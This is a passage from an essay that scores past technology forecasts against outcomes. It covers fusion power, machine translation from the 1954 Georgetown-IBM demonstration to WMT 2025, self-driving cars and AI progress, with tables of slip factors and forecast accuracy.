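*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that Helion has since weakened both promises. Polaris now only has to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which it could do while using far more electricity than it makes. Helion says it dropped "net electricity" because the term was poorly defined. Its website now says that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", without explaining what those are. In the summer of 2026, a Helion executive said that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts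 in 2028, and that full power would come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The Microsoft contract requires a grid connection and the start of operations by the end of 2028, so Helion could meet it without delivering what most people understood by the announcement.

Two physicists have also questioned whether Helion's approach can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions looked "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion needs the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably won't. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than past estimates assume, and can do so before the nuclei cool. Alexander Graham Bell similarly answered Simon Newcomb that a builder could change the design,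 but Bell could point to a model that had flown. Helion publishes less than its competitors, so outsiders have little evidence to check its reply against.

Investors are still funding fusion companies. A week after Neuhauser's report, Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round, bringing the round to $500 million (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, 2026). Pacific Fusion has begun building a test facility in New Mexico (TechSpot, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*, 2026). Almost every developer except Helion has aimed for the 2030s or later, so most private forecasts can't be checked yet.

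### The record

| Who and when | Claim | Stated ground | Date implied | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | A method for controlled fusion energy in 20 years | No known obstacle, fast progress in fission | 1975 | 1991 or 2022, depending on the reading | 1.8 or 3.4 |
| Cockcroft, January 1958 | 90% certain of fusion in ZETA | Neutrons | Already done | Withdrawn by May | None |
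| Cockcroft, September 1958 | Break-even may take 10 years | Thonemann's judgement | 1968 | Lasers 2022, magnets open | 6.4, or at least 6.8 |
| Teller, 1958 | Usable fusion energy this century | Comparison with early flight | 2000 | Open | At least 1.6 |
| ERDA, 1976 | Demonstration reactor, if funded at Logic III | Plan of successive machines | 1998 | Condition not met | Cannot be scored |
| ERDA, 1976 | Princeton's test reactor starts | Project under way | 1981 | December 1982 | 1.3 |
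| NIF, 2009 | Ignition | Simulations | 2012 | December 2022 | 3.9 |
| ITER partners, 2006 | First plasma | Engineering design | 2016 | Open, now planned for 2034 | At least 2 |
| CFS, 2021 | SPARC running | Magnet test | 2025 | Still in assembly, August 2026 | At least 1.2 |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | Earlier prototypes | 2024 | Goal weakened, not reported by September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
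| Helion, 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft | Progress towards Polaris | 2028 | Not yet due | Open |

Fusion power has been delayed despite scientific progress. According to the IAEA booklet, the triple product doubled every 1.8 years after the invention of the tokamak, a pace that multiplies it about 100,000 times in thirty years. The best tokamak results then changed little after the late 1990s, while researchers waited for ITER. In 1995, a physicist could reasonably have concluded from the growth in the triple product that break-even was near, but that growth didn't show whether materials would survive years of neutron bombardment, whether a plant could make its own tritium, or what the electricity would cost.

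Researchers' estimates of the wait for fusion power have shrunk, but by much less than the time that has passed. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted trends to how many years away each one placed fusion power. The expected wait fell by about 2.5 years per decade for a first electricity-generating plant and by 4.3 for a commercial plant. If the forecasts had been accurate, it would have fallen by ten. The sample is rough because it counts old jokes about fusion being "always 50 years away" as forecasts. Takeda is also chief strategist at a fusion startup. He and his colleagues reject the joke because the estimated wait fell from 28.3 years in 2003 to 17.8 in 2023. Adding each of their estimates to its year gives arrival dates of about 2012 for forecasts made in 1993, 2031 for those made in 2003,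 and 2041 for those made in both 2013 and 2023.

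## How did machine translation defeat both its promoters and its critics?

Nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion, but computers now translate between many languages about as well as people do. This took decades longer than the early promoters of machine translation expected. In 1960, a critic argued that no imaginable program could work out the meaning of a simple English sentence. His argument was much better than Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane, and it looked right for half a century.

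### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page.

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how little the system contained. Its dictionary had 250 items, counting stems and endings separately, with at most two English equivalents for each. The system chose between equivalents and set the word order using six rules, which took into account only neighbouring items. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "angle" or "coal". The machine printed "angle" if the next item was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

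The team picked sentences that the rules could handle. There were just over 60, mostly about organic chemistry, and many repeated one pattern with different nouns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "They obtain iron out of ore". About 20 covered other subjects. These impressed the reporters most, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. No sentence was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins accepts that the program did produce the translations, but it could have translated new sentences only if they followed the same patterns. When the Georgetown researchers received a government grant in 1956, they studied the program for a few months and then abandoned its approach.

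Léon Dostert, the head of Georgetown's language institute, led the project with IBM's Cuthbert Hurd. He forecast that machine translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might well be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins doesn't know whether Dostert said so. That would be 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. But a larger vocabulary contains more words with several meanings, and the demonstration had avoided most of that problem by allowing each word at most two equivalents.

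A writer of the time called the demonstration "simply a 'Kitty Hawk' flight". The comparison was too generous, because the demonstrated system could not be improved the way the Wrights' 1903 machine could.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, had organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952. Dostert went to it as a sceptic and came away an enthusiast, but Bar-Hillel grew more sceptical over time. By the end of the decade he was attacking the field's main goal, which he called fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning translation as good as a qualified human's with nobody correcting the output.

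Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, built his case on a short story. Little John was looking for his toy box, and finally he found it. "The box was in the pen." John was very happy. If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, every reader knows which is meant. The argument then goes like this:

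1. Some sentences contain an ambiguous word that a translator must resolve, because the other language has a different word for each meaning.
2. The surrounding words do not always resolve it. Readers understand the story because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen.
3. A machine therefore needs knowledge of the world to translate such sentences reliably.
4. Nobody can give a machine that knowledge.
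5. Such sentences will sometimes occur, so a machine can't match a qualified translator unless a person corrects its work.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might conceivably do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for building one that could.

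Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain. That can make the job seem almost finished, even though the four remaining words are the ones that easy methods can't settle. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain beyond "every conceivable effort".

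Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like his example occurred, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. He wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and build machine translation systems that worked with a human editor. He attached the argument to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which has a section describing commercial systems of this kind as "attainable in the near future". Other researchers found his criticism persuasive. Oettinger (1963) agreed with its main outlines and blamed "overzealous propagandists" for the popularity of full automation.

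### The ALPAC report

In April 1964, at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to review machine translation. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, defined machine translation as translation without any human editing. By that definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and the committee concluded that "none is in immediate prospect". According to the translation company Pangeanic, ALPAC also found human translation cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers.

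American funding then shrank. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few US institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. But work continued, and Pangeanic considers the report's impact exaggerated in some respects.

The 1954 demonstration had helped to attract funding, but it later counted against the field. ALPAC pointed out that the sentences printed in 1954 had needed no editing, whereas the output of later Georgetown systems did, which made it look as if the researchers had gone backwards. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the later systems had to translate texts that nobody had chosen to suit them. Even so, ALPAC was right about machine translation's immediate prospects.

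### Knowledge that nobody had to write down

For another two decades, most systems depended on dictionaries and rules that people wrote by hand. Around 1990, researchers at IBM instead trained a program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program used the paired sentences to estimate which words were likely translations of each other. From about 2014, researchers replaced these statistical systems with neural networks, which learn to turn a whole sentence into numbers and produce a translation from them. Google Translate began to switch in 2016. The best systems are now large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

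Language models learn much of what the universal encyclopedia would have contained, including the usual sizes of toy boxes and playpens, without anyone having to write it, because this knowledge helps them predict text. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly concluded that a machine couldn't have it because he assumed that people would have to supply the facts and the rules for reasoning from them. Bar-Hillel (1959) came close to the alternative by encouraging research on "machines that will learn to translate", though as a basic problem rather than a way to build a useful system soon. His survey the following year criticized "the overestimation of statistics".

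Bar-Hillel confused two kinds of impossibility. Explaining why each known method fails is enough to show that something is impossible by known methods, but showing that it is impossible by any method also requires ruling out methods nobody has thought of yet, which usually takes a law of nature or a mathematical proof. Bar-Hillel had good evidence that no method of 1960 would work. But he wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could interpret his sentence, and his only evidence about the imaginable ones was that nobody had described one. Newcomb made a worse mistake, because the Wrights flew with the kinds of materials and engine that already existed when he ruled them out.

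### Parity, one sentence at a time

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored its translations and those of professional translators one sentence at a time, and the scores did not differ significantly.

Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk gave translations from the same experiment to professional translators. These raters had no clear preference for the human version when they compared single sentences for accuracy, but they preferred it when they compared whole documents. Some mistakes are visible only across sentences, as when a system translates the same name two different ways. In Bar-Hillel's example, someone who sees only "The box was in the pen" can't tell which translation of "pen" is wrong.

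Other researchers noticed that part of the Chinese test material was a translation from English, which made it easier to translate back. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual comparison, now uses texts originally written in the source language and has people judge the translations in context.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, human translations were often no longer the best. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had people evaluate translations for 16 language pairs, usually by marking the errors in each passage and scoring it out of 100. Professional human translations, available for 15 of the pairs, were best or tied for best in only six. From English into Russian, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5. The human translators had not, however,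 checked their work as thoroughly as they would for a published book or a legal document.

Human translations still came first in several languages, including Estonian and Japanese. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6. Many systems wrote formal standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic. Gemini matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs, but one of these was English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, where Gemini scored 9.8 and the human 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and the systems often wrote Swahili instead. Because even the human translation scored below 10, the comparison is weak evidence of who translates Maasai better.

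The type of text also mattered. Speech was hardest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts full of mistakes. Fiction surprisingly scored highest, but the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story, which Kocmi and colleagues had not selected for difficulty as they had the news and speech. Error counts also miss much of what readers want from fiction, such as the author's voice. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap with somewhat older systems, which were more accurate than the human translator but less fluent.

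Bar-Hillel's preferred arrangement, a machine working with a human editor, still does very well. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the entries in that year's comparison. Human-edited machine translations had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The model may have ranked the translations written from scratch lower because their wording was freer, so their rank is weak evidence of their quality.

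The best systems still fail on many sentences that a human translator can handle. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, including Sennrich, 2026) collects 3,456 of them in 109 languages. An example was accepted only if nearly all the systems tried on it failed. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." To translate this into Czech, the translator has to know that the nurses are men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a word for female nurses. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only about 42% of the examples in the main text-only test. More than a quarter of the full collection involves words with several meanings, and many examples depend on metaphors, slang or local customs.

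These failures don't necessarily mean that the models lack the knowledge. When Zouhar and colleagues showed a group of models the rules for judging each translation, the models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of the rules give away the answer, for example by stating that the nurses are men. But a model that missed this presumably already knew that men run in men's races and failed to use that knowledge. The low scores also exaggerate how bad the translations are. People who hadn't seen the rules gave Gemini's translations an average of 77 out of 100 and the human translations 81.

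Bar-Hillel said that by high quality he meant the work of an average translator, who also makes mistakes. A machine that sometimes misreads "pen" can still match that translator overall by making fewer errors elsewhere. The last step of his argument was therefore too strict, because it assumed that failing to resolve an occasional sentence would keep a machine below human quality.

### The record

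Dostert's forecast was decades too early on any reasonable reading. Free but rough translation between several languages became available on the web in 1997, 43 years after his forecast. Even if we allow him the full five years, the slip factor is 43/5 = 8.6. If he meant translation good enough to rely on for ordinary purposes, the neural systems of 2016 are a better match, and the factor is 62/5 = 12.4.

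Bar-Hillel also made the more modest claim that full automation would not come "in the foreseeable future". That claim held for over fifty years, long enough for a translator in 1960 to rely on it until retirement.

| Who and when | Claim | Stated ground | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Machine translation in important areas of several languages within three to five years | A demonstration with 250 dictionary items and six rules | 1957 to 1959 | Decades late, with a slip factor of 8.6 or 12.4 |
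| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Fully automatic high-quality translation is infeasible | It needs knowledge that nobody can give a machine | None, or the foreseeable future | Sound for the methods of 1960, refuted for many language pairs by 2025 |
| ALPAC, 1966 | No machine translation of general scientific text in immediate prospect | Review of existing systems | Next few years | Right |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Human parity on Chinese-English news | Ratings of single sentences | Already done | Did not hold for whole documents |

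## What does self-driving show about the step from demonstration to everyday use?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought machines would never translate well because nobody could supply all the knowledge they needed. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane reasoned similarly about driving in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could hardly do. A driver weighs so many factors, they wrote, that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the turn. Within four years, engineers had cars making such turns on a closed course. The public had to wait another thirteen years to hail a car with nobody at the wheel, and driverless taxis still account for only about one in every 10,000 miles driven in the United States.

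### From the desert to the street

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen started on a 142-mile route, and the one that got farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 DARPA held another race over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

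Neither race tested Levy and Murnane's example of a left turn across traffic, because the desert had no traffic. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* explains that the driver has to find a gap in one stream of cars and sometimes avoid a second. DARPA included such turns in a third contest, on a disused air base in November 2007, and six of the eleven finalists completed the course. The winning car relied largely on rules that engineers had written. It measured the distance and speed of approaching cars with lasers and radar, and turned if the gap was long enough. So people could find rules for an ordinary left turn after all, but it was much harder to prepare a car for everything unusual that might happen during one.

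### What the companies promised

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. In September 2012, its co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience the technology. Waymo, as the project is now called, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's remark implied a wait of at most five years, but it took eight, a slip factor of 1.6.

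In 2013 Nissan promised "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020". In 2016 BMW said it would bring "highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021", and Ford announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for a ride-hailing service in 2021. Nissan and BMW have sold cars that assist an attentive driver, but none of the three carmakers has delivered what most people would have understood these announcements to mean. Ford gave up on its plan in 2022 and closed Argo AI, the company it had been relying on. The slip factors are already between 1.8 and 1.9.

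Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave much shorter deadlines. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch". Tesla had not made that trip by the end of 2025, so the slip factor is at least 7.6. In April 2019 he told investors that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road", because a software update would convert cars that customers already owned. Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026.

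Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a chart of 20 such predictions by executives. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counted 18 whose deadlines had passed and none that had come true. But he chose them to illustrate hype, so they are not a fair sample of company forecasts. He also doesn't count a car as self-driving if it can get help from a remote worker, which rules out every robotaxi service he discusses.

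### What the sceptic predicted

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most are of the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast can fail only if the event comes early, so Brooks gets credit however long progress stalls. Even so, he was taking a risk in 2018, when many executives expected driverless cars within three years.

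He said that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. This was a good forecast, since Waymo passed ten cities in 2026. He also said that no driverless taxi would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area of one major city. In 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". The service had arrived eight years early, but he did not count his forecast as a clear miss, because the cars have remote help and will stop in fewer places than human drivers. Most passengers would count the service, which makes the slip factor at most 0.5, since it arrived in about six and a half years and he had allowed at least fourteen.

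Some of his other recent judgements also look wrong now. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away" from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. By December that vehicle, the Cybercab, was operating in Austin and Dallas, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. He had also dismissed Tesla as irrelevant to whether self-driving succeeds in the United States.

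Other people declared the sceptics right too soon. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the service. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo kept operating, and it was giving 25 times as many rides in April 2025 as in May 2023.

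### Late 2026

Waymo now runs in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Three of them, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, opened to everyone in October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

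Waymo's weekly rides have grown quickly, but more slowly than their earlier trend suggested. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that they had risen from 10,000 to 250,000 in two years and calculated that, at that rate, they could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 the figure was about 400,000, and Waymo then aimed for a million by the end of the year. In November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million", and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, considers the target highly improbable.

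Tesla's service is smaller than Waymo's but growing fast. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that it had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by late July and more than a million by early September. In one week of October it drove 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin, and Musk said the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for the spring. Across all cities, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week that spring, while Tesla's best week was 558,000. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether these included supervised ones.

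In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides in a week by October 2025, about as many as Waymo gave a week that April. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets there.

Self-driving cars still account for a tiny share of US driving. Americans drive roughly 63 billion miles a week. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo was driving 6 million miles a week by late November, and adding Tesla's best week brings the total to about 6.6 million, or 0.01%. The share of US ride-hailing trips is larger. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts it at 0.27% at the end of 2024. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, assumed this share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little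 attention to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city.

### Why it took so long

In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. At that rate, a car would still need a human to steer for about 700 yards of a 20-mile commute, so its driver couldn't sleep or stay at home. A demonstration shows that a system can do something under certain conditions, but a taxi service has to cope with whatever happens on millions of trips. AI models show a similar gap between benchmark scores and useful work.

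Rare events still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Engineers can fix each such problem once they know about it, but a growing fleet keeps meeting new ones. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into work zones, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

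The worst events are also the hardest to measure. The United States has about one fatal crash for every 90 million miles of driving. If a driverless car is exactly as safe as that, and its fatal crashes happen at random, then

**P(no fatal crash in *n* miles) = e^(−*n* / 90 million)**

where e is about 2.718. For 10 million miles this gives 89%. A company with a clean record over that distance has therefore shown almost nothing about fatal crashes, because even a car no safer than a human would probably have had none. The probability falls to 5% at 270 million miles, so a company needs a clean record over that distance to show, with 95% confidence, that its car is at least as safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation got nearly the same answer, 275 million miles, in 2016. With two fatal crashes on the record, the requirement rises to about 570 million.

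Waymo took about ten years to drive its first 10 million miles. At that pace, 270 million miles would have taken 270 years. In the second quarter of 2026, it drove 50.7 million miles without a human driver, a rate that would reach 270 million in 16 months. But a company can drive that much only if it already has a large service, so regulators and customers have to accept the cars before the evidence on deaths is complete. A major software change also makes the earlier miles less relevant.

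Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. Waymo estimates that average human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, on the kinds of streets it uses. By the same calculation, 14 million miles without such a crash would show that its cars match human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer on those streets, even though the company did the analysis itself. However, the human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record also doesn't show whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They have been involved in at least two. Other drivers appear to have caused both, but both still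 count in the comparison because human crash statistics also include drivers who weren't at fault.

Regulation explains only part of the delay. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Waymo did not open in Austin until 2025. Companies could have launched there much earlier if their cars had been ready.

Cost has been another obstacle. Removing the driver saves a wage, but the company then pays for sensors, depots, remote staff and cars that wait for customers. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't report Waymo's losses separately, but the group of businesses that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Investors have been willing to cover Waymo's losses. The company raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

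### What counts as self-driving

At Level 4 of driving automation, a car needs no human to take over within a stated area and conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive itself anywhere. Brooks argues that robotaxis fall short of Level 4 because they call on remote workers, and he says they are believed to do this every few miles. The California data suggest that they do it much less often. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles, though this count may leave out help that didn't involve a stop.

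The term "self-driving car" has also changed meaning. Brooks recalls that it used to mean a car that a family could own and send wherever it liked, whereas people now use it to mean a taxi. Tesla says private customers may receive a Cybercab by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that they would not be able to use it.

Brin's forecast is a success or a failure depending on which definition we choose:

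| What "ordinary people can experience this" means | When it happened | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|
| They can ride with an employee ready to take over | 2017, in a Waymo trial near Phoenix | 0.9 |
| They can ride with nobody at the wheel | October 2020 | 1.6 |
| They can ride in a car that never needs remote help | Not yet | At least 2.8 |
| They can own a car that needs no driver | Not yet in the United States | At least 2.8 |

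Brin didn't specify which of these he meant. The engineer Steven Shladover was clearer in 2016, when he wrote that cars able to drive themselves in every situation (Level 5) would not arrive until 2075. Waymo's success in 15 cities doesn't refute that forecast, because its cars are not Level 5.

### The record

| Who and when | Claim | Stated ground | Date implied | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
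| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | Too many factors | None | Done on a closed course in 2007 | None |
| Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving within five years | Google's test drives | 2017 | October 2020, with nobody at the wheel | 1.6 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Autonomous driving in several models | Its own research | 2020 | Only driver assistance | At least 1.8 |
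| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production | Partnership with Intel and Mobileye | 2021 | Only driver assistance | At least 1.8 |
| Ford, 2016 | High-volume driverless vehicle in a ride service | Investment in sensors and mapping | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| Shladover, 2016 | No car drives itself in every situation before 2075 | Difficulty of proving software safe | 2075 | Open | None |
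| Musk, 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | New hardware in every Tesla | 2017 | Not done by the end of 2025 | At least 7.6 |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Software update for existing cars | 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 | At least 4.5 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Usual speed of deployment | 2025 or later | Right, if remote help is allowed | None |
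| Brooks, 2018 | The same in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028 | Usual speed of deployment | 2028 or later | Open, with Waymo in 15 | None |
| Brooks, 2018 | Taxis with a free choice of stops no earlier than 2032 | Usual speed of deployment | 2032 or later | 2024, if remote help is allowed | At most 0.5 |
| Brooks, 2026 | Tesla is years from deploying a taxi without a steering wheel | Tesla's record and its new design | 2028 or later | In service in two cities by December 2026 | At most 0.5 |
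| Waymo, 2026 | A million paid rides a week | Recent growth | End of 2026 | Not yet due, but unlikely | Open |

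## How well have forecasts about AI itself done?

Companies promised self-driving cars too early, and the first AI researchers were also too optimistic about machine intelligence in general. In recent years, most forecasters have instead underestimated the speed of progress, at least on tasks that can be scored. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. This was about 28 years before the typical researcher in a recent survey expected AI to solve a problem of that kind.

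### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the forecast, which gives a slip factor of 4. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be working on the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

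Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors. Researchers also disagreed with each other. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

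Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that discussed it as something they might see soon. One search for published forecasts found only three from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task, and AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against overpromising. The early record is therefore closer to one large failure than to the seventy years of failed promises that people often describe.

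The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of the period, and Muehlhauser judged his 1965 critique largely correct about the methods of the time. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. Bar-Hillel's argument about translation failed because of the same confusion.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

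The early predictions are hard to score because few came with a probability or a clear test. More recently, researchers have collected probability forecasts and compared them with what happened. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasters showed no overall bias, but only because their errors cancelled out. They underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

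A larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
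|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, both far worse than they would have scored by answering 50%.

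The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 32 times as much as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

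The AI Digest survey tested people who expected much faster progress. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | At the start | Forecast | Result |
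|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
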